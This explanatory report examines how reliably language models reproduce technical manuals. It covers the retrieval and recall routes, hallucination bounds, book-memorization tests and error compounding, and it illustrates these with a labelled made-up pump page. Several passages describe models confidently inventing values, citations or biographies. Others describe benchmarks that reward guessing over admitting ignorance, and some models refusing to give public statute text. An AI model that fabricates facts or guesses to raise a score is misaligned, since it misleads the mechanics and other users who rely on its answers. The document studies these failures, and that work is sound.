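# How reliably language models reproduce text and diagrams from technical manuals, and what happens to users who rely on them

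## What it means to reproduce a manual faithfully

A technical manual explains how to install, operate or repair a particular piece of equipment. People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for the same information, such as what torque a bolt needs, which step comes first or how the wires run. One reason is to save time. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that aircraft technicians spend 20 to 40 percent of their time searching for information. Work on one connector in the Airbus A320's anti-skid system required 62 manual sections and 11 supplementary documents.

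An answer is faithful to a manual if someone who follows it does what they would have done with the manual open. It can reword the manual but must keep specifications such as torque values the same. An answer can make good engineering sense and still misreport the manual. For example, a model might give a torque that suits most bolts of a certain size when the manual specifies a different torque for the bolt in question.

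### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, while a part number may take several. The model uses the tokens it has so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks one, appends it and repeats the process, without looking anything up, until the answer is complete.

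The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. During training, the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true next tokens more probable. Manuals from the public web may be in that collection, but the weights do not store them as files. The model can reproduce a passage almost word for word if it appeared on thousands of pages, but from a passage in one obscure manual it may learn only the general style, such as how a torque instruction is worded but not the torque value.

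After training, the weights normally stay fixed and the input varies. The input is everything the model receives before it writes the next token: the user's question, the service operator's instructions, any attached document, and the answer so far. A manual can therefore affect an answer through the weights, the input, or both.

### Routes from the manual to the answer

Recall is the production of a passage from a model's weights alone, with no source supplied. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the usual test is whether a model can retrieve facts using only the information in its weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that will probably continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest". A model also relies on recall when a user asks for the wheel-nut torque of a popular car without attaching the manual. If the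 model did not learn the figure in training, it still computes probabilities for the next token and can still produce a number. Hallucinated recall is output that a model presents as the content of a document that does not contain it.

Copying requires the passage to be in the input already, as text. If a user pastes a procedure into the chat and asks for step 4, the model only has to repeat the characters. Transcription starts from an image, such as a scan or a phone photograph of a page, so the model has to turn shapes into characters and can misread a smudged 3 as an 8.

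In retrieval, a search program looks through a collection of documents and places the passages it finds in the model's input, before the model copies, transcribes or rewords them. Ha and colleagues built such a system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. Their software stores every page as an image, finds the five pages that best match a technician's question and passes them to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which writes the answer. The search can miss the right page, or the model can misstate a page it was given. Systems that work on extracted text have another weak point, because they often need to extract tables separately from the rest of the document, according to *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025).

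Software that the user does not see determines which route a file takes. As of June 2026, ChatGPT outside the Enterprise plan extracted the digital text of an uploaded document and discarded its images, according to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*. A wiring diagram in such a file never reached the model, so any answer about it had to come from the surrounding text or from the model's weights. Enterprise users could attach a PDF to a message and have ChatGPT read its figures, but ChatGPT used only the text if the same PDF was stored as a project file, according to OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ*. OpenAI's programming interface for software developers sends the model both the text and the page images of a PDF, but only the text of a Word file, according to the company's *PDF files* guide. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also converts each PDF page to an image and supplies the extracted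 text with it, so that its model can copy and transcribe within one answer.

### Why the user cannot see the route

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that a model can produce identical text whether it took the information from a document or made it up from memory. An instruction such as "Tighten to 25 N·m" could therefore have come from a manual or from memory, even if it has a citation. The paper calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model used the source to construct the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, van Dort and Heuss traced the decision to cite largely to shallow cues, such as a name that occurs in both the document and the question.

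Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that adding four words to a passage can make a model cite it. They had a model with 7 billion weights answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then took four words from the model's answer, added them to the end of a passage it had not cited, and ran the question again. On one set of questions, the citation moved to the altered passage in 52 of 371 cases, although the passage that supported the claim was still there. Across four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 3 to 15 percent.

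Text that a model presents as a quotation may also differ from the source. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to put quoted evidence in brackets. Depending on the model and the questions, between 37 and 96 percent of the bracketed spans appeared word for word in the source. On questions about aviation and space, the range was 75 to 96 percent. Larger models may well do better, but a reader who sees only the brackets cannot tell which quotations are exact.

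The user can also ask the model what it relied on, but the reply is also generated text and can be wrong. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines two kinds of error. An omission is leaving out a source that influenced the original answer, and a false attribution is listing one that had no influence.

Even attaching the manual does not guarantee that the answer comes from it. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the fact. Some models answered from the statement and others from their training. In one model, rewording the question alone changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) found that a model followed the claim that grass is purple in 90 percent of prompts that said it was "definitely" purple,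 but in 14 percent of those that called the claim an unverified rumor. These are one-line contradictions about capitals and colors, which are very different from a manual page. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that a coherent passage of about 120 tokens shifted all 31 models toward the supplied text, so attaching the manual probably helps, but the dependable check is still to compare the answer with the page.

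### What a manual page contains

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch described a typical aircraft manual in its *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992). For each system, the manual gives a description detailed enough for diagnosis, the specific values to achieve (torques, pressures, dimensions, timings) and the steps, in order, for removing and replacing parts. A separate illustrated catalogue contains drawings of the parts and their part numbers. Ha and colleagues also count warnings and cautions as their own category. Some drawings and tables have to be read together. In the military service manuals collected for *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026), small numbers in a drawing refer to rows in a parts table.

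The following page is made up. It describes no real product, and nobody should use its values.

> Coolant pump P-40, revision C (made-up example)
>
> The cover closes the front of the pump housing and holds the gasket in place.
>
> WARNING: Disconnect the battery before you remove the cover.
>
> 1. Fit a new gasket.
> 2. Insert the six cover bolts, part number 40-118-B, and tighten them by hand.
> 3. Tighten the bolts to 25 N·m in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6.
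> 4. In the same order, turn each bolt a further 90 degrees.
>
> Figure 1, wiring. Parts: battery, fuse, switch, motor, lamp. Connections: battery to fuse, fuse to switch, switch to motor, switch to lamp, motor to battery, lamp to battery.

In a real manual, the figure would be a drawing of the listed connections. N·m stands for newton-metre, a unit of torque, or turning force.

A model can paraphrase, shorten or drop the opening sentence about the cover without changing the mechanic's work. It can reword the steps but must keep their number and order. It can convert the torque to other units, but the conversion must be correct. 25 N·m is about 18 pound-feet, so writing "25 pound-feet" would lead the mechanic to overtighten the bolts by roughly a third. The model can reword the warning but must place it before the work it applies to. It can change the layout of the wiring figure as long as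 it keeps the topology, meaning which parts connect to which. A redrawn figure that runs a wire from the battery straight to the switch may look tidier than the original, but it leaves out the motor's fuse.

A critical field is a value, unit, part number, step or warning that, if altered, changes what the user does. Part descriptions are a borderline case. Kumar and colleagues found models writing "self-locking nut" where the parts table has "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". A mechanic would recognize the nut, but searching the catalogue for the model's wording might fail.

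An airline's engineer may have to reject a reworded step that a home mechanic can accept. The UK CAA's *145.A.45 Maintenance data* requires a maintenance organization to transcribe the data accurately onto its work cards or refer precisely to the task in the manual. Signé and colleagues, some of whom work for the aerospace company Airbus Protect, warn that paraphrasing a procedure may invalidate compliance with it.

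### How a reproduction goes wrong

Errors fall into five types, and the pump page can illustrate each.

- Invention: the answer adds "Apply thread-locking compound to the bolts", an instruction that is not on the page.
- Substitution: 25 N·m becomes 35 N·m.
- Omission: the answer ends after step 3, and the bolts never get their last 90 degrees.
- Reordering: the answer has the mechanic tighten the bolts in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.
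- Misapplication: the answer gives 20 N·m, which is correct for revision B of the pump, to someone who is working on revision C.

Misapplication is the hardest error to catch because the model quotes the wrong passage accurately, so comparing its output with that passage shows no difference. The title page shows when a passage is for the wrong equipment model or revision, and the British rules require data that are both current and applicable to the job. There may be no such sign when a passage is for the wrong situation. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) describes manuals at the shipbuilder Fincantieri in which two procedures, 11-A and 11-B, match the same symptoms, and the right one depends on the cause of the failure. A language model can also return a real step that does not fit what the user reported, which Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) call forced mapping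 in *DIAGFLOWBENCH*.

### Measuring the difference

Two measures recur in research on reproduced text. Exact match gives an output 1 if every character agrees with the source and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A program can compute it by building up from short beginnings of the two texts. Write d(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. Then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and otherwise

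d(i, j) = min[ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c ],

where c is 0 if the two latest characters agree and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. Text at distance 0 from its source is verbatim, and text that differs by only a few small edits is near-verbatim.

Neither exact match nor edit distance measures how harmful an error is. Exact match gives a pump page 0 whether its opening sentence is reworded or its torque value is wrong. Edit distance treats the wrong torque as the smaller error, because rewording the sentence may take dozens of edits, while changing 25 to 35 takes one and leaves more than 99 percent of the page's characters intact. A useful comparison therefore has to check critical fields, such as torque, separately.

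The accident behind the AAIB report shows how serious a one-character difference in a part number can be. In June 1990 the left windscreen of a BAC One-Eleven airliner blew out at about 17,300 feet. The captain went halfway through the opening before the cabin crew grabbed him, but he survived. The parts catalogue specified A211-8D bolts. A maintenance manager had fitted a new windscreen with 84 A211-8C bolts, which were about 0.026 inch thinner but could still engage in the nuts, and they gave way on their first flight. The old windscreen had also had the wrong bolts for four years, most of them A211-7D, which were a tenth of an inch too short. Both wrong numbers differ from the right one by a single character.

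## Theory: why a model writes a plausible passage it does not remember

### Many manuals teach the form, few teach the value

A model can learn the wording of a torque instruction without learning the torque, because the wording recurs in thousands of manuals while the value may appear in only a few documents. If the cover bolts of a fictional pump, the P-40, need 25 N·m, a model can learn that only from documents about the P-40. If its training data included none, or it retained nothing from them, the model spreads its probability over the torques that other manuals give for similar bolts, and the instruction it writes reads just like a correct one.

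In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with about 44 million weights, on generated biographies of invented people. Each person had six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was across the whole population. They then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and only afterwards learned which birthplace belonged to whom. A model trained on text about many machines, each mentioned a few times, may likewise learn the usual range of torques without learning the torque of a given bolt, though real training text is far messier than these biographies.

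When the models learned facts about individuals, they also began giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data, though with less confidence than about people they had seen.

Training a finished model further on a manufacturer's own manuals may not close the gap. When Zucchet and colleagues took models trained on one set of biographies and trained them further on biographies of new people, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people within a few hundred training steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in helped only partly.

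### Why true training data still lead to false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general argument that a model will produce false statements even if it trains only on true ones. The argument concerns pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, before the developer trains it to behave as an assistant.

The argument divides all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. For the pump's cover bolts, "25 N·m" is valid, any other torque is an error, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. Now imagine a sorting test on a mixture of texts, half of them valid and half random errors. Any language model can take this test: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

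error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate on the left is the share of the model's own output that is false.

Sorting can fail in two ways, and both lead to false output. If a model gives an error a probability above the threshold, it will write that error at least as often as the threshold implies. If it gives a valid text too little probability, putting it below the threshold, most of the missing probability goes to errors, because probabilities add up to one. The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mixture. The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

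The last term, δ, measures calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days when they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the source of the training data. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

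A pretrained model must therefore make errors wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart. Spelling follows patterns, so models make few spelling errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares arbitrary facts to pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could work out from photographs of the pets. A part number such as 40-118-B is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday.

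### The bound from facts seen once

For arbitrary facts the argument yields a number. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, published an early form of it, and the 2025 paper extended it to cover questions and "I don't know". Let N be the number of question-and-answer statements in training, s the share of them whose question occurs exactly once, and m the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with at least 99 percent probability,

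error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose a training collection contains 100 million statements, each giving the torque for one bolt in one machine. Each torque has 101 possible values, 100 of them wrong, so m is 100. Of these statements, 30 million are about bolts that appear in no other statement, so s is 0.30. The bound is then 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.015 − δ. If the model is well calibrated, δ is close to zero, and at least 26 percent of the model's output on such questions will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm comes close to the bound, with an error rate here of no more than 30 percent.

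The once-seen share estimates how much the collection missed. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see new species fairly often. Similarly, if 30 percent of the torque statements concern bolts that appear only once, about 30 percent of further questions will concern bolts that do not appear at all. The bound therefore holds even for a model that retains everything in its training data, and real models also lose some of those facts.

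The bound applies less well to torque values than to part numbers. The proof assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, but a bolt's size and material narrow the torque down. If only five values are plausible, m is 4, the second term is 0.5, and the bound falls below zero, where it is uninformative. A model can then guess right more often, but its wrong guesses will also look more reasonable to a mechanic. Part numbers fit better because thousands of alternatives are plausible and the size of the bolt does not reveal the right one. The bound also needs a lot of data, since with 10,000 statements the third term alone is 0.90.

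*Innovation* (2026) points out a related limit of the 2023 version, which becomes uninformative for a large enough collection unless one assumes something about how probability is spread over the unseen facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, hallucination nevertheless rose with the share of new facts, as the theory predicts.

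Models can also be wrong about things that their training data repeats. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that models rarely get a country's capital wrong but have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. They suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing such things. Models could likewise misquote a manual that hundreds of websites host. Still, *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about rarer concepts, and found that they treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. If a user asks for a torque value from a revision that the manufacturer never issued, the model may well invent one.

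### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train models to be useful and honest, which reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests undermine this training by rewarding guesses. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model assigns 25 N·m a 40 percent chance of being right, its expected score is 0.4 for answering and 0 for abstaining. Any answer with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score below an answer with factual errors. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores.

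Accuracy can be misleading because it does not distinguish false answers from declined questions. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 percent. But o4-mini gave false answers to 76.8 percent of the questions and GPT-5-mini to only 20.8 percent, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. When the instructions said that wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's.

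The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the scoring rule in the question. With a penalty of 3 points, the 40 percent guess at the torque has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, and answering beats abstaining only above 75 percent confidence. A penalty of t/(1 − t) sets that threshold at confidence t. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than a program that always answers "I don't know". The right penalty depends on the use. In the paper's example, a false capacity limit for an elevator is a more serious error than an invented acronym.

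### Abstaining and looking things up

Kalai and colleagues argue that the theorem does not prove every model must hallucinate. A database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in the technical sense, because it abstains far more often than ordinary text does, but this would not matter to a mechanic using it. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models, and later training can avoid it.

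Models vary greatly in how often they decline to answer instead of writing something plausible. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people, many of them little known. Some models often declined, while others never did and always produced a confident biography.

Having a model answer twice and abstain when its answers disagree also reduces false answers, but it loses some correct ones. Kalai and colleagues tested this with four models on every SimpleQA question. Going by their scores, Gemini 3 Pro's false answers fell from about 28 to 9 percent of questions, while its correct answers fell from 71 to 61 percent. A user can do much the same by asking for a torque in two separate chats. If the answers differ, the user has good reason to distrust both. Agreement proves little, because the false answers on the remaining 9 percent of questions had passed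 the same check.

When a search puts the right page in a model's input, the model can copy the value instead of recalling it. The theory still applies when the search fails, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards a guess whether or not the model searched first. The model may therefore guess the missing value from what it learned in training. Copying can also go wrong for other reasons, and experiments are needed to identify them.

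### A familiar name without the fact

A model can abstain at the right time only if it has some internal signal that it lacks the fact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They traced the model's computation through "features", patterns of internal activity that respond to particular concepts, and then strengthened or weakened features to see whether the answer changed.

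In a chat, a group of features that lead to "I can't answer" is active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the refusal and the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognize, it declined to answer. After they artificially strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess.

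This mechanism can fail because it can respond to a familiar name even when the model does not know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors.

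A question about a popular car or aircraft could fail in the same way if the familiar name suppresses the refusal and the model supplies a torque value it never learned. This extrapolates from findings about people to questions about machines. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they had to change features by large amounts to get these effects, so other mechanisms must be involved.

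*HalluSAE* (2026) linked two internal features to errors that substitute one number for another, and two others to errors that swap names. A post on the forum LessWrong, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of whether a question has an answer is separate from its tendency to abstain. If this holds more widely, a model could represent a question as unanswerable and still answer it.

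### How small errors add up over a page

A procedure is much longer than a single fact. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n tokens right with probability pⁿ. For a procedure of 2,000 tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a perfect procedure |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14% |

This calculation uses the strictest standard, exact match. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that under this standard a single wrong token makes the output a failure, whatever follows it, whereas an ordinary answer can contain an odd word and still be acceptable if its meaning is recoverable.

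The formula also assumes that every token is equally hard and that one error does not make another more likely. Neither is realistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, and replaces the single rate with two:

P(all correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key their error rate and e_non the much lower rate for the rest. Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 tokens belong to torques and part numbers and go wrong 1 percent of the time, while the others go wrong once in 100,000. The procedure is perfect about 59 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the expected errors fall on those 50 tokens. The model gets 99.97 percent of tokens right overall, yet there are about four chances in ten that at least one critical value is wrong.

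An early error also stays in the model's input and can cause errors in everything after it, as *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) explains. A model that mistakenly switches to revision B of the pump manual at step 2 may continue with revision B's values to the end. At a given average accuracy, this clustering leaves more pages perfect but puts more errors on the rest. At 99.9 percent accuracy, a 2,000-token procedure has two errors on average. If errors occurred independently, about 14 percent of procedures would be perfect. If they always came in runs of ten, runs would be a tenth as common as single errors, so about 82 percent of procedures would be perfect and the rest would contain ten errors or more.

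None of these formulas can predict how often a particular model will misstate a particular manual. The once-seen bound averages over a whole class of questions, and applying it requires counting facts in training data that developers rarely open to outsiders. Later training also changes the result by an unknown amount. The compounding formulas need error rates and some measure of clustering, which have to come from tests on the model and manual in question.

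## Memory tests: how much training text models can recite

To test a model's memory, researchers choose a text that was probably in its training data, give the model a short excerpt or only the title, and measure how much of the rest it reproduces. Most of these tests use novels, because authors are suing AI companies over copyright.

### The prefix test

In the standard test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage, called the prefix, and compares the model's continuation with the remaining 50 tokens, or about 38 words. In the simplest version, the software always picks the most probable next token, and the model passes only if its continuation matches exactly.

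In ordinary use the software usually picks at random among the likelier tokens, so one prefix can lead to different continuations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore computed the probability of the exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

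Even if each token has a 90 percent chance, p is only about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand tries. To check this threshold, they ran the test on four books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to it.

A threshold strict enough for a copyright dispute can be far too lenient for someone relying on the text to make a repair. Suppose a model has a 99 percent chance of reproducing each of 49 tokens in a passage, but only a 10 percent chance of reproducing the torque value. Then p, the chance of reproducing the whole passage, is about 6 percent. That is sixty times the threshold, so the passage counts as memorized even though the model usually gets the torque wrong.

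### A few books almost whole, most hardly at all

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers moved the 100-token window along each book ten characters at a time and recorded how much of the book lay inside continuations that each model could reproduce.

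On random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B passed only about 0.6 percent of the time. The model had memorized less than 2 percent of most books, but nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, in three models trained on both.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% |
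|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% of the book | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Larger and newer Llama models generally memorized more, but models of similar size from different developers varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4 and 6 percent. A recall result for one model is therefore a poor guide to another, and all of these models are now old.

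The result also depends on how much text the tester supplies. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent from 800-token prefixes. A mechanic who asks a one-line question supplies none of the manual's wording, and may get less of its text from the same model than a tester who pastes in several pages.

In the most extreme case, Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the first few words of *Harry Potter* and generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and other formatting, but very occasionally the model skipped a one-line paragraph. Such omissions hardly matter in a novel, but they could in a manual, where a one-line paragraph is often a warning or a step.

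Popularity partly explains why models recite some books better than others. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B 500 tokens of a book at a time and compared the model's next 30 tokens with the original. The model typically reproduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which has more than 400,000 ratings on Goodreads, perfectly. It reproduced almost none of *Rosin the Beau*, which has two ratings and may never have been in the training data. Across 32 books, the correlation between ratings and recall was 0.5 in a version of the model adapted for the experiment, so popularity would account for only about a quarter of the variation. Ma and colleagues treat popularity as a proxy for the number of copies online, which is probably what matters.

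Models can also recite parts of a document they never trained on, if those parts appear elsewhere in their training data. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues got it to continue passages of one such book that quoted the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a multilingual model, given half of a web page from its training data, rarely reproduced the rest. In some English and French documents it did reproduce boilerplate, such as page headers, and then continued on a different topic. A model might likewise recite a manual's standard battery warning word for word and then invent the procedure that follows.

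### Scoring long passages

The prefix test covers about 38 words at a time. For longer output, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces near-verbatim recall (nv-recall), the share of a book's words that the model produces in long, nearly unbroken runs and in the right order.

Suppose a manual has 1,000 words. A model reproduces 70 words of it exactly, writes 35 N·m where the manual has 25, and then gets the next 60 words right. After a long stretch of its own invention, it reproduces another 40 words exactly. The scoring program works as follows:

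1. It finds the matching runs, which are 70, 60 and 40 words long.
2. It joins runs that are at most two words apart. The first two become one block of 130 matched words, because only the torque value separates them. It then drops any block under 20 words.
3. It joins blocks that are at most ten words apart and drops any block under 100 words. The 40-word run is too far away to join, so it goes.
4. It divides the matched words by the length of the manual: 130 / 1,000 = 13 percent.

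With the correct torque, the score would have been 13.1 percent.

The 100-word minimum makes a coincidental match very unlikely, as a copyright claim requires. It also makes nv-recall a poor measure of how well a model reproduces a manual. The score hardly changes when a critical field is wrong, and it leaves out short passages that are entirely right. The four steps on the made-up pump page total fewer than 50 words, so a model that recited only those steps, even perfectly, would score zero.

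Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Two of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, continued *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when asked directly, with near-verbatim recall (nv-recall) of 76.8 and 70.3 percent. Each figure comes from a single run on one of the most widely copied novels. In most of the experiments on the study's eleven copyrighted books, nv-recall was 10 percent or less.

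### Continuations that are nearly right

An exact-match test misses passages that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also counted continuations within five token edits of the original. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in that data. The share of passages the model could reproduce rose from 1.42 percent for exact matches to 2.57 percent with near matches included.

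With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* also counted as memorized only when the test allowed small edits. The model could not have produced the exact text of 1,289 of these, because the test limited it to the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Typical edits were harmless, such as a space after a dash, a different spelling or a slight change of syntax. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel.

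The allowance of five edits would also accept a dangerous change. On the pump page, "turn each bolt a further 60 degrees" differs from the original by one number. Models make plausible replacements like this when they recite rules. In *CLaw*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the text of Chinese statutes and examined the errors of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest. Some errors were small changes that altered the legal meaning of a provision, and others mixed in text from a different article.

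### Memory or a good guess

A correct completion does not prove that a model memorized the passage, because some text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from articles written after training ended. The model could not have memorized the later passages, so any it completed correctly must have been predictable. When it had to produce only ten tokens, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages and about a quarter as many of the later ones. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the only later passage it completed turned out to be older text that had probably been in the training data.

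A torque value is much shorter than ten tokens, and a bolt's size already narrows it down. A model that correctly answers "25 N·m" may therefore have guessed the value rather than recalled it, and may get the next bolt wrong. To tell guessing from recall, a tester has to ask similar questions about machines whose manuals appeared after the model's training.

A model can also retain traces of a text that no user will ever extract. By the same kind of comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, some of the remaining passages would take several times the age of the universe to extract. A mechanic looking up a value needs it to appear on the first attempt.

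### Refusing and paraphrasing can look like forgetting

Many of the figures above come from base models, which have only been through pretraining and continue whatever text they are given. The public mostly uses chat models, which developers often train not to recite. Ma and colleagues tested both versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the same nine books. The base version recited *Alice* perfectly, while the chat version's scores were close to noise for every book. The version adapted for the experiment started from the chat model and recovered about 90 percent of *Alice*, so the text was still in the weights.

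A model may also paraphrase text that it could recite. *ParaPO* (2025) presents a method for training models to reproduce less of their training text verbatim. Manufacturers generally hold copyright in their manuals, so a chat model might reword a procedure for the same reason that it rewords a novel. Although rewording protects a novel's author, it could alter a critical field in a procedure.

Refusals distort tests even when copyright doesn't restrict the text. Xu and colleagues found models refusing to give the text of public statutes. OpenAI's o1 came last in one of their tasks partly because it often gave replies such as "I cannot tell you the answer", which the test did not separate from wrong answers. The difference matters a lot to a mechanic, who will turn to the manual after a refusal but may not after a wrong value.

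The wording of the prompt also affects what a test measures. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) tests recitation of 3,165 provisions with a prompt that prohibits paraphrase. In *GPBam* (2026), Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues asked for the exact wording of German provisions but invited a detailed summary if the model could not supply it. Their score gives partial credit for overlapping wording, so a middling result could come from a faulty recitation or from a summary of the kind the prompt allowed.

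### Training a model to quote

Developers can also train a model to quote more. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced Quote-Tuning and tried it on small open models. The main experiment used Llama 2 7B Chat and 20,000 questions people had typed into Google. The model wrote several answers to each question, and a program measured what percentage of the 25-character strings in each answer also appeared in Wikipedia. The program then selected two answers of similar length, one of which quoted more. Further training on these pairs made the model more likely to give answers that quoted more.

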